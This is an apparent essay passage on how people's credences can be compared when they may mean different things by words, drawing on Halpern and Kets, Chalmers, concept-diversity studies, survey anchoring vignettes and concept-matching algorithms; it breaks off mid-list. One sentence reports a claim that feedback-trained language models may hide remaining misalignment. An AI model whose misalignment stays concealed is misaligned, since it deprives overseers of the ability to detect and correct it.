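The bound uses prior probabilities, so it doesn't limit disagreement on the rare day when the ambiguity matters. If drizzle is falling and everyone can see it, Ruth's credence in rain is 1 and Omar's is 0, although drizzle had a prior probability of only 0.05. Halpern and Kets exclude this case by requiring that every state be reachable from the actual one. A state is reachable if a chain of states connects it to the actual one and, at each step, someone in the group can't tell one state from the next. When everyone can see the drizzle, no chain leads from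 a drizzly day to a dry one, so the requirement isn't met.

Two people can use a word for years without noticing that they mean different things by it, and then disagree completely about a single case. Until that case comes up, the difference may be unimportant because it almost never affects their credences, in which case it was reasonable not to look for it.

### Different priors or different meanings

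If Ruth gives a statement probability 0.7 and Omar gives it 0.5, and both know they differ, they may have different priors or mean different things by the statement. Halpern and Kets show that these explanations aren't interchangeable.

We can always replace different meanings with different priors by making one copy of each state for Ruth and another for Omar, and describing each copy as its owner would. Each person gives probability 1 to their own copies and 0 to the other's. The drizzle becomes two possible situations, "rain" and "no rain". Ruth is certain of one and Omar of the other, and both now use "rain" in the same sense. Every sentence about who believes what has the same truth value as before.

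But the new description is misleading. Ruth and Omar agreed about the weather in the original example, so the distance between their credences about the states was 0. In the copied version it is 1, the maximum. Someone who hears only their credences can't tell which description is right, but could find out by asking whether drizzle counts.

We can't always replace different priors with different meanings. Halpern and Kets's counterexample needs a third person, Carla, who is in the valley and knows whether it is raining there. Ruth gives "it is raining in the valley" a credence of 2/3 and Omar gives it 3/4. Both are certain that Carla believes it is raining there if and only if it is.

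Ruth and Omar must have different priors. If they had a common prior and differed only in what they meant by "raining", the states Ruth calls rainy would have a prior probability of 2/3, and the states Omar calls rainy would have 3/4. But each is certain that the rainy states are those in which Carla believes it is raining. Everyone who is aware of the ambiguity uses Carla's own meaning to work out what she believes, so there is only one set of such states, and it can't have both probabilities. Halpern and Kets also prove that in every model where the same sentences hold, all three mean the same thing by "raining".

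Burge's doctor can play the same role as Carla. If the patient and his neighbour are both certain that the patient has arthritis in his thigh exactly when the doctor believes he has, a difference between their credences can't come from meaning different things by "arthritis". The word means the same for both of them because they defer to the same person, even if neither could define it.

In a companion paper, *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, Halpern and Kets (2018) prove that any statement in their logic that could be true when people interpret words differently could also be true when they interpret them the same way. The logic has sentences about what people believe, but none about what words mean unless we add them. So reports of credences can sometimes prove that people share a meaning, as with Carla, but can never prove that their meanings differ. To prove that, we need statements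 about what the words mean. Halpern and Kets still think it useful to model ambiguity directly, because a difference in meaning gives a reason for a difference in belief. Different priors can fit almost any disagreement without explaining it.

### Divergence and misalignment

In psychology, *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between "divergence", a difference between judgements, and "misalignment", a difference between the mental representations behind them. It measures divergence as a distance between beliefs, such as the difference between Galileo's and Pope Urban VIII's credences in the statement that the Sun is the centre of the universe.

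Misalignment measures how much two people's representations differ. Researchers usually ask each person to rate how similar pairs of items are, and then correlate the ratings. Suppose a follower of Ptolemy rates the similarity of the Sun and Mars at 8 out of 10, because he counts both as planets, and rates Earth–Mars and Sun–Earth at 2. A follower of Copernicus rates Earth–Mars at 8 and the other two pairs at 2. The correlation between their ratings is −0.5, whereas 1 would mean they saw the same pattern of similarities.

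Divergence and misalignment can occur separately. Galileo and the Pope would have given similar probabilities to most predictions of where the planets would appear, so a comparison based on those predictions would have shown agreement. Oktar and colleagues give the modern example of compulsory vaccination. One person thinks vaccines come from scientific research and another thinks they come from companies seeking profit. If each trusts those institutions, both may give a credence of 0.8 to "vaccines should be mandatory". Conversely, two people may both attribute vaccines to research and still diverge because one distrusts researchers. A study that didn't measure trust would find them aligned.

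They argue that the distinction affects how to resolve a conflict. If two people only diverge, giving them the same evidence seems to be enough. But if they represent the evidence differently, sharing it can drive them further apart, even if both reason well. Suppose two people have a credence of 0.5 that humans are warming the climate, and both hear a source assert it. One thinks the source would assert this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The other thinks the source tends to mislead, and reverses the figures. Their credences are now 0.8 and 0.2. If they then hear a second source, which each regards as they did the first and treats as independent of it, their credences become about 0.94 and 0.06.

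Oktar and colleagues therefore recommend looking for evidence that distinguishes between the representations. Someone who thinks science is corrupt may learn little from another study of vaccine benefits, but more from evidence that scientists are relatively unbiased. Early astronomers had the same difficulty with the stars, which look the same size all year. One side explained this by putting the Earth at the centre, and the other by putting the stars very far away. Observations of Venus were more useful because the two theories made different predictions about them.

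This is good advice, but "misalignment" covers more than differences in concepts. The two people who disagree about the source can mean the same thing by "humans are warming the climate". They differ in their prior beliefs about it, and could state that difference in words they share. The same is true of the people who disagree about where vaccines come from. The astronomers' similarity ratings are a better sign of different concepts, though even these ratings depend on which items the researcher includes.

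Detecting misalignment also takes more work than detecting divergence. One question may reveal different credences, whereas comparing representations requires answers to many. Oktar and colleagues argue that training a language model on people's ratings of its answers reduces its divergence from the raters' judgements, but may leave the model misaligned and make the misalignment harder to find.

### Barring the contested word

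If two people mean different things by a word, more evidence about its subject won't end their dispute. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it, behind it and on its other side. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

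For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal in the broad sense if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. Citing Burge, he thinks it is too narrow to define a verbal dispute as one in which the two sides express different propositions with the same sentence. Suppose both sides use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it, and the community has only one meaning. They then express the same proposition, and one of them is wrong about it, but the dispute is just as pointless as it would be if they expressed different propositions.

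In his test for this, the two sides stop using the expression, which nobody has to define, and look for a sentence in the remaining words that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and if they can't find one, it probably was. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, after giving up the word "planet", that they disagree only about how astronomers should use it.

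When the dispute is about what something is, Chalmers replaces the word with a numbered term for each meaning. For example, one person may hold that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their disagreement is about more than the word. If they agree about everything that either kind of freedom makes possible, they were arguing only about the word.

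The test separates Burge's patient from Dalton. The patient and his doctor differ by 0.9 on "I have arthritis in my thigh". Without the word "arthritis", they may agree that his joints are inflamed, that his thigh hurts and that nobody yet knows why. By Burge's account they have contradictory beliefs, but none of the disagreement is about the state of the patient's leg. (If the patient also thinks one disease is causing both pains, and the doctor doubts it, part of the dispute is real.) Dalton and the modern reader can give up the word "atom" and still disagree about whether anything can split the smallest particles of gold. A shared concept therefore makes contradiction possible, but we need the sentences that don't use the disputed word to see whether the contradiction matters.

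Avoiding a word can also expose a disagreement that the word concealed. Suppose two people accept "the man went round the squirrel", but one thinks he only circled the tree, while the other thinks the squirrel sat still and he saw its back. When they describe what happened without saying "went round", they find that they disagree about whether he saw its back.

Some people will insist that they still disagree about which kind of freedom is really freedom. Chalmers answers that, once they agree on everything else, only a question about usage remains. He accepts that usage can matter when a law or a contract contains the word. It also matters when we compare beliefs. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over, but an interpreter still needs to know what each side meant in order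 to translate whatever else they say.

### Words with no replacement

Barring a disputed word to test whether a disagreement is verbal can fail when too few words are left to state the disagreement. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral term is "good". If two speakers disagree about whether an act was good and we bar the word, they can no longer state any moral disagreement, but this doesn't show that their dispute was about language. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare in a language as rich as English, arising only for especially primitive concepts, which he calls bedrock concepts. He suggests that, for some philosophers, moral responsibility is one of them.

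Suppose two people agree that a man lied to his dying brother, that the lie comforted him and that nobody else ever found out. One says the lie was wrong and the other says it wasn't. If we bar the word "wrong", they will use "ought", "bad" or "blame", and if we bar those as well, they may have no way left to state their dispute. They may disagree about morality, or they may mean different things by "wrong", and we can't find out which by barring words.

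This problem is probably more common between people with different conceptual schemes than Chalmers's examples from English suggest. His test works only if the two sides understand the remaining words in the same way. An eighteenth-century chemist who gave up the word "phlogiston" would have restated his view in terms of "principles" and "elements", which are just as hard for a modern chemist to translate. Chalmers allows us to repeat the test on any replacement word that is also in dispute, but the two chemists would soon be left with only words for what they could see and weigh. They could compare their expectations about flames and metals, but the comparison would leave out much of what the eighteenth-century chemist believed about why things burn.

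A person whose judgement both sides accept would help, as Carla does with the rain in the valley. If the two people who disagree about the lie were both certain that it was wrong exactly when some third person believed it was, they could conclude that they meant the same thing by "wrong". But few people treat anyone as that kind of authority on morality.

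## How far people's concepts differ, and how surveys correct for it

People usually discover during an argument that they mean different things by "planet" or "freedom". Psychologists have tried to measure how often people's concepts differ without anyone noticing. Survey researchers compare the answers of thousands of strangers, so they also need a way to correct for these differences.

### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

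Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. The nine others make 36 pairs, and everyone saw each pair twice. Each time, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

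People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between different people at 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures can't be the probability that two random people agree. If a share p of people choose the whale and the rest choose the penguin, that probability is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, the rate for people tossing coins. The 33 per cent must come from some other measure, perhaps one that corrects for chance, and people probably agreed more often than the paper suggests.

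The main result comes from a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and it doesn't depend on this figure. A single group would explain the answers badly, and a separate group for each person would explain them perfectly but tell us nothing, so the model strikes a balance between these extremes. It starts out weighted towards few groups, and it assumes that people in the same group agree on a question 88 per cent of the time, the rate at which individuals agreed with themselves.

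We can use the model's formulas to calculate how much two people's answers must differ for them to count as having different concepts. If we apply the model to just two people, each question they agree on multiplies the odds that they share a group by about 1.76, and each disagreement divides those odds by about 4.1. They therefore end up in the same group if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

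Among the roughly 90 people who judged each word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for an animal and 9 to 19 for a politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14 to 70 per cent for an animal and 13 to 33 per cent for a politician.

Marti and colleagues used a method ecologists developed to count species to estimate how many groups exist beyond the sample. If many species turn up only once in a sample, many more probably haven't turned up at all. Suppose 90 people fall into eight groups, four of which contain one person and two of which contain two. The basic formula adds (89/90) × 4²/(2 × 2), or about four unseen groups, for a total of twelve. The paper's version includes a further correction and gives estimates of up to about 50 variants for a single word.

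These estimates depend heavily on people who are the only member of their group, and some of those people may have been careless. Marti and colleagues excluded nobody and modeled everyone's answers as equally reliable, so someone who clicked at random would look like someone with a rare concept. Groups with many members are better evidence that people's concepts differ.

### Do people know that others differ?

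People typically guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with their answer, whether few or most actually did. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought they were in the majority. The guesses rose reliably only when actual agreement rose above about 80 per cent.

Marti and colleagues conclude that people greatly overestimate how far others share their concepts. Their result better supports the narrower claim that people don't know which of their answers are unusual. Someone who doesn't know which questions divide people would do best to guess the average level of agreement every time, which would be far too high for some questions and too low for others. Average agreement on a choice between two options is at least 50 per cent. So if the average guess was about two thirds, people overestimated agreement by at most about 17 percentage points overall.

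The narrower claim still matters for comparing beliefs. Ruth and Omar can allow for their different uses of "rain" only if they suspect that they differ on whether drizzle counts. Knowing that a tenth of their shared words are unreliable wouldn't help them much if they didn't know which ones.

### Different groups, same word

Two people can fall into different groups even if they apply a word to exactly the same things. Suppose one thinks a penguin is more like a chicken because both are birds, and the other thinks it is more like a seal because both swim in the sea. They still agree on which animals are penguins. If one gives a credence of 0.7 to "there is a penguin on the beach" and the other gives 0.5, we can subtract one credence from the other as usual. Verdejo, who argues that Dalton and a modern reader have the same concept of an atom, would say that these two have the same concept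 of a penguin but understand it differently.

An earlier study is more relevant here because its participants had to apply words. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) recruited 104 people and kept the answers of 93. They asked, for instance, whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether dusk is day or night. People who disagree on the first question will give different credences to "an adult was in the car" even when they all know that the only person in it was a 17-year-old. The study covered ten common words and ten political ones, and found about five variants of each word's meaning.

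Martí and his co-authors chose borderline cases to get a rough estimate of the most that people's concepts could vary. Yet the later study, with ordinary questions about ordinary animals, generally found more variants. One likely reason is that it used 36 questions about each word, while the earlier one used only ten, so people had more ways to differ. The number of variants therefore depends on the questionnaire as well as the word, and we shouldn't say that English has five concepts of "adult" and ten of "finch".

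Marti and colleagues checked their results with a different task. They asked 1,000 new participants whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues note that people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. They again found between 6 and 11 groups for animals and between 6 and 16 for politicians.

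They also report that the number of groups for each word matches closely between the two experiments, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity unless the numbers vary a lot. For example, two unrelated lists with averages of 11 and 9 and standard deviations of 4 and 3 would score about 0.89. The second experiment confirms that people differ consistently, but it gives little evidence that the same words divide people in both experiments.

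### Different words, same similarities

People can agree about which things are alike and still divide them into different categories. In 1999 the psychologists Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman, with several colleagues, showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Participants named the objects and sorted them into piles by similarity. The most widely used name covered 19 objects in English, 28 in Spanish and 40 in Mandarin. The three groups agreed much more closely about which objects were alike than about which should share a name.

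This resembles the case of the two oil traders, who think about the same range of prices but draw their boundaries in different places. An English speaker and a Mandarin speaker can see the same similarities between two containers and still have no exact one-word translation for "jar" in "there is a jar on the shelf". We will exaggerate the difference between the speakers if we infer from their different names that they see containers differently, and we will mistranslate the sentence if we assume that their words match because they see the same similarities.

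### The company a word keeps

Asking bilinguals about thousands of words in dozens of languages would take far too long, so *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) used text, mainly from Wikipedia, to compare words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. A program represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words near it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

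To compare "beautiful" with French *beau*, the method finds the 100 words on the list of meanings that are closest to "beautiful" in English, then measures how similar their French translations are to *beau*. The alignment of the two words is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged with the result of starting from French. The closest English neighbours are "colourful" at 0.55, "love" at 0.53 and "delicate" at 0.51. The similarities of their French translations to *beau* are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. With only these three words, the correlation would be about 0.16. It is low because "love" ranks second in English but first in French, not because the French figures are lower overall, since subtracting the same amount from every figure leaves a correlation unchanged.

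Even within one language, alignment is well below 1. When Thompson and colleagues compared two different collections of English text, the average was 0.53. Across languages, "food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" only 0.12. The best aligned words were for numbers, periods of time and close relatives, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84.

Words for relatives score high, although some of them, such as "uncle" in Northern Sami, are among the clearest cases where exact translation fails. This is possible because the measure doesn't test whether two words cover the same people. Swedish *mormor* and *farmor* presumably both appear near the words for "mother", "child" and "old", as "grandmother" does in English, so both could align well with "grandmother" even though each covers only one side of the family.

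Number words show the opposite problem. The Danish word for 60, *tres*, comes from "three times twenty", and the word for 70 from "three and a half times twenty". Thompson and colleagues found that these irregular Danish number words align slightly less well with other languages than regular ones do. Yet *tres* and "sixty" are exact translations, so an English speaker's credence of 0.8 in "sixty people came" can be compared directly with a Dane's.

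The measure probably also picks up differences in what people write about. If one country's writers mention dogs mostly as pets and another's mention them mostly with sledges, the words for "dog" will have different neighbours even if they apply to the same animals. Thompson and colleagues found that languages align better when they share a history or when their speakers have similar cultures or live close together. These factors together account for about 36 per cent of the variation between pairs of languages. Thompson and colleagues reasonably argue that random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but differences in topic would, so it doesn't establish that the words differ in meaning. Quine's example of the fly that helps people to recognise rabbits raises the same difficulty.

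Thompson and colleagues checked their scores against bilinguals' ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translations are in meaning. The correlation was 0.33, so alignment accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A rival method scores two languages as similar when they use one word for the same pairs of meanings, as Hungarian uses *hét* for both "seven" and "week". By their calculation, this method accounts for 6.5 times less of the variation, or under 2 per cent. Earlier researchers had used it and found no effect of culture, which they took as support for a universal stock of concepts. Thompson and colleagues also found no effect when they used it on their own data. So the researchers reached different conclusions about human concepts partly because they measured different things.

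Findings from studies of text also sometimes conflict. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relation between how concrete a meaning is and how well it aligns across languages. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. They compared how words are organised within and between areas of meaning, not each word's nearest neighbours. Their result fits the common expectation that "stone" is easier to translate than "justice", but neither study shows how often translating either word changes what someone is taken to believe.

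To find out which situations people think would make a sentence true, it would be better to ask them to apply words to described cases, as Martí and his co-authors did, and to include ordinary cases as well as borderline ones. Similarity ratings and neighbouring words are only indirect evidence of this.

### Rating yourself and rating Moses

A survey can go wrong even if everyone understands the question in the same way, because people may use the answers differently. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example from India. Kerala has the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, and also the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has poor medical facilities, low life expectancy and the lowest rate of reported illness. For the same diseases, people in the United States report even more illness than people in Kerala. Going by these reports, Bihar would be the healthiest of the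 three. Back-translating the questionnaire wouldn't reveal the problem, because the words for "good health" may be exact equivalents.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote this example and propose a remedy called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people from short descriptions. In a survey on political influence, all the imaginary people lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say they and each of these people have in getting the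 government to address issues that interest them, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say").

All respondents read the same description of Moses, so if one rates him 1 and another rates him 3, they are using the scale differently. We can adjust for this when we interpret their ratings of themselves.

Researchers used this method in China and Mexico. People in China rated their own political influence higher than people in Mexico did, but the correction reversed the ranking. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a blog post on the method, attributes the reversal to lower standards in China for what counts as having a say. According to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ, external evidence makes it obvious that the corrected ranking is right.

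The simplest correction uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose Mei, in China, and Rosa, in Mexico, answer as follows.

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Mei's self-rating is one point higher than Rosa's, but Mei puts herself level with Moses, while Rosa puts herself level with Jane. Three vignettes divide the scale into seven places, because a person can be below Moses, level with him, between him and Jane, and so on up to above Alison. Mei is in the second of these places and Rosa is in the fourth. In general, J vignettes give 2J + 1 places, of which J are level with a vignette and J + 1 are below, between or above the vignettes.

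The new numbers only give a ranking. The difference between Jane and Moses needn't be as large as the difference between Alison and Jane, so we can't say that Rosa has twice as much influence as Mei. We also don't know whether people's scales are evenly spaced.

Sometimes the method gives only a range. If a third woman gives a 2 to Moses, to Jane and to herself, she could be in the second, third or fourth place. The textbook chapter *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends also treating two vignettes as tied when someone rates them in the wrong order. Extra vignettes narrow the range only if they describe people near the respondent's own level. For example, a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day wouldn't help measure most people's fitness.

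Vignettes take up interview time, so King and his co-authors also developed a statistical model that needs them from only some respondents. The model assumes each person has an unobserved level of influence and a set of thresholds, such as the point at which "little say" becomes "some say". It estimates how the thresholds vary with characteristics such as age, and applies the result to people who never saw a vignette. This works well only if such characteristics predict how people use the scale, and there is some evidence that they do. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study of survey answers in Qatar, cites earlier research on the effects of sex, education and employment. But the paper is mainly about how individuals can use scales differently even within a single, culturally cohesive population. The model would miss any differences that the recorded characteristics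 don't predict.

### When the correction fails

King and colleagues state two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale for themselves as they use it for the vignettes. It fails if someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes applies a higher standard to herself than to them when judging who has "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of influence in a given vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some people think a description is about elections and others think it is about personal connections.

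Some algebra shows how far response consistency can fail before the correction does harm. Let A be the rating Mei would give herself if she used the scale in the standard way. Her own use of the scale shifts her self-rating by s and her vignette ratings by v. Her self-rating is therefore A + s, and subtracting v leaves A + s − v. If s and v are equal, as response consistency requires, the result is exactly A.

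If s and v differ, the remaining error is s − v, which is smaller than the original error when v is between 0 and 2s. So if Mei adds 2 points to her own rating, the correction helps if she adds more than 0 but less than 4 points to the others. But if she adds 1 point to her own rating out of pride and takes half a point off everyone else's, the correction increases the error from 1 to 1.5. The 2009 *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that this is rare, because the same person with the same biases gives both ratings. That seems plausible for a question about clean water, but less so for one about being a good parent.

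For some subjects, researchers can check the corrected ratings against an independent measurement. They tested people's eyesight in Slovakia and China with an eye chart and found it substantially better in Slovakia. People's ratings of their own eyesight gave the reverse order, and adjusting the ratings with vignettes corrected it. This is good evidence that the method can remove a serious error. But with only two countries, the corrected order could have been right by chance, and it doesn't show that the size of the difference was right. Researchers also have little need for vignettes where they can use a direct test such as an eye chart.

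When researchers have no independent measurement, they can check whether respondents rank the vignettes in the expected order. If many people in one country think that Moses has more say than Alison, they have probably understood one of the descriptions differently. King and Wand's *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007) develops further methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

The correction can go wrong even when people everywhere rank the vignettes in the right order. Suppose people in one country assume that any citizen with a grievance can approach a local official, whatever the vignette says. They will rate the influence of Moses, Jane and Alison one point higher than people elsewhere do, but in the same order. The researcher will conclude that these people are generous with the scale, and will wrongly take a point off their self-ratings.

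### The anchor-item problem

Most questionnaires have no vignettes. Researchers instead ask several questions about one latent variable, a quantity that they don't observe but use to explain the answers. They then test whether the questions work in the same way in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the latent variable tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. In a common model, the average answer to a question is

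x = τ + λη,

where η is the latent variable, for example trust in doctors, λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of trust, and τ is the average answer at the zero point of the trust scale.

Researchers usually test for invariance in stages. They check that the same questions go together in both groups, then that each question has the same λ, and then that it has the same τ. If only the λs are equal, they can compare how trust changes with age in the two groups. To say which group trusts doctors more, they also need equal τs. (Invariance is only one of the kinds of equivalence that survey researchers look for. Johnson, in *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research*, reviews several others and recommends using more than one method.)

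The τs are hard to test. Suppose people in the north and south of a country answer three questions about trust in doctors, and every λ is 1.

| Question | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors tell patients the truth | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Doctors know their job | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| I would follow a doctor's advice | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Each difference is the real difference in trust, which is the same for all three questions, plus a bias specific to that question. This gives three equations with four unknowns, so to solve them we have to assume that at least one question, called the anchor item, has no bias. If the anchor is the question about truth, north and south trust doctors equally, and the other two questions exaggerate trust in the south by 0.5 and 1.0. If the anchor is the question about advice, the south trusts doctors more by one point, and the other two questions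 understate the difference. Both solutions fit the answers perfectly.

Interviewing more people would give more precise estimates of the differences, but it wouldn't help us choose an anchor. Adding a fourth question wouldn't help either, since it brings one more equation and one more unknown bias. We can raise the real difference by any amount and lower every bias by the same amount, and the answers stay the same. In Almasy's terms for inverse problems, this change is an invisible object. The data show that at least one of the questions about truth and advice is biased, but not which one.

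To avoid choosing, some researchers compare each question with the average of the others. King and colleagues object that this is inconsistent, as the example shows. When we test the question about truth, we assume that the other two are unbiased on average, so the real difference is 0.75. But when we test the question about advice, we assume the same of the first two, so the real difference is 0.25. Deleting the question that looks worst has the same drawback, because the truth and advice questions look equally bad here, and the result depends on which one we delete.

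Another approach is to trust the result that most questions give. If the differences had been 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, most researchers would have taken 0.5 as the real difference and looked for something wrong with the third question. This is sensible when biases arise separately, for instance from unrelated mistakes in translation. But several questions can share a bias. If people in the south take "doctor" to mean a family doctor and people in the north take it to mean a hospital consultant, the answers to every question containing the word may shift by about the same amount. If most of the questions contain it, most could then give the same wrong difference.

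Some researchers use questions that experts believe to be unbiased as anchors. King and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the experts know. The same objection applies to vignettes, as the example of the local official shows, because researchers have to assume that people in every country see Moses in the same way. Some anchors are still better than others. It is easier to check that people everywhere understand what it means to collect signatures on a petition than that they understand "having a say" in the same way. For trust in doctors, researchers could also find out how many people take the pills their doctor prescribed, although that partly depends on what the pills cost.

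## Matching concepts by their relations to one another

Vignettes and anchor questions both rely on something that researchers assume everyone understands in the same way. Some psychologists and computer scientists think we can often match concepts without that assumption, because each concept has a distinctive place among a person's other concepts. For example, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "shark". If a German speaker has a word whose distances from her other words follow the same pattern, it probably means "cat", and we can work this out without consulting a dictionary or pointing to a cat.

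### Eight ways to match one game

Ann and Bo's game, in which three numbers that sum to 15 win, shows how much relations alone can tell us. We can pair the nine numbers with the nine cells of a noughts-and-crosses grid in 9! = 362,880 ways. Suppose we know nothing except which triples of numbers win and which triples of cells form a line. The winning triples of numbers are

Eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15: 1 5 9, 1 6 8, 2 4 9, 2 5 8, 2 6 7, 3 4 8, 3 5 7 and 4 5 6.

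The number 5 belongs to four of these winning sets, each even number belongs to three, and 1, 3, 7 and 9 belong to two each. On the grid, the centre is on four lines, each corner is on three and each of the other cells is on two. So 5 must go in the centre and the even numbers in the corners. We can put 2 in any of the four corners, but 8 must then go in the opposite one, because 2, 5 and 8 are a winning set. That leaves two corners for 4, and choosing one fixes the place of every other number. There are therefore 4 × 2 = 8 maps, which are the magic square with its rotations and reflections.

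The winning lines rule out the other 362,872 maps but can't narrow the choice any further, because the grid is symmetrical. A symmetry rearranges the members of a system without changing any relation between them, so it turns any map that fits into another that fits equally well. (The shifted cities need no symmetry, because that argument changes the predicates along with the names.)

Ann and Bo can compare their credences about groups of moves as well as about opening with 5. All eight maps pair even numbers with corners. Ann gives 0.8 to an opening with 2, so her credence in an even opening is at least 0.8. Bo gives 0.9 to two of the corners together, so his credence in a corner opening is at least 0.9. Neither credence can exceed 1, so they differ by at most 0.2, whichever map we use.

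More relations would remove the symmetry only if both players had them. Ann knows that 2 is less than 4, and Bo knows that the top left cell is next to the top middle one, but neither relation has a counterpart among the other player's concepts.

### Churchland and his critics

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space whose dimensions are the features that matter to a person or a neural network. In a space for faces, for example, one dimension might be the width of the nose. Two concepts are similar if they are close together.

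In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore repeat an objection they had made for several years, that matching concepts by their relations doesn't tell us how to compare positions in spaces with different dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and someone else has never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that theirs lacks. How many such differences can there be before your concepts of Nebraska stop being similar? Fodor and Lepore argue that this is the old problem of which beliefs belong to a concept, restated in geometrical terms.

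Laakso and Cottrell (2000), in *Content and cluster analysis*, reply that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. We can measure the distance between each pair of points within each network and correlate the two lists of distances, just as psychologists correlate two people's similarity ratings to measure misalignment. With m items, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances. Rotating or enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation.

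Laakso and Cottrell had tried the method in an earlier paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received measurements of the light in one of four numerical codes, as if the networks were species with different eyes. Networks trained on any of three of the codes arranged the colours in similar ways, with correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks that learned from the same code but had different numbers of internal units, from 3 to 10, had an average correlation of 0.93.

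These results answer Fodor and Lepore less well than they first appear to. In the second experiment, networks that learned from different codes had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training. All the networks also had to learn the same five categories. And the method can measure how similar two networks are only if we already know which points correspond, which we know here because each point carries the label of the colour sample that produced it.

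Fodor and Lepore object that the dimensions of such a network are the activity levels of its units, and that similar patterns of activity needn't have similar meanings. They also imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, although one thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. On their reading, Churchland compares the two people only on the dimensions they share, so he has to say that their concepts of a rock are similar.

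The rock example is a good argument against ignoring the extra dimension, but Laakso and Cottrell's distances include it. Suppose a rock and a brick are 1 unit apart for the first person. If the second person also puts them 9 units apart on animacy, their distance for that person is √(1² + 9²), or about 9.1. That would lower the correlation between the two people's distances. We would still need to decide how low the correlation can go before two people no longer share a concept, so the question about Nebraska remains unanswered.

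### A matching algorithm, step by step

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, address the harder task of finding which of one person's concepts match which of another's. Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only two tables, each listing the distances between one person's concepts. It gives every possible pairing a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5, and adjusts the strengths over many rounds.

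Suppose an English speaker's distances are 2 for cat–dog, 4 for cat–shark and 5 for dog–shark, and a German speaker has the same distances between *Katze*, *Hund* and *Hai*. Each round has three steps.

1. The program works out the support for each pairing. For cat–*Katze*, it compares each distance from "cat" with each distance from *Katze*. Distances E and F match to the degree e^(−|E − F|), which is 1 if they are equal and 0.37 if they differ by 1. The program multiplies each match by the strength of the pairing at the other end, so the match between cat–dog and *Katze–Hund* counts for more once it has begun to pair "dog" with *Hund*. It then divides the total by 2, the number of other concepts. At the start, the support for cat–*Katze* is (1 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 1) × 0.5/2 = 0.57. The support for cat–*Hund* is (1 + 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.37) × 0.5/2 = 0.39.
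2. It works out the competition, which is the average strength of all the pairings that give either word a different partner. At first this is 0.5 for every pairing.
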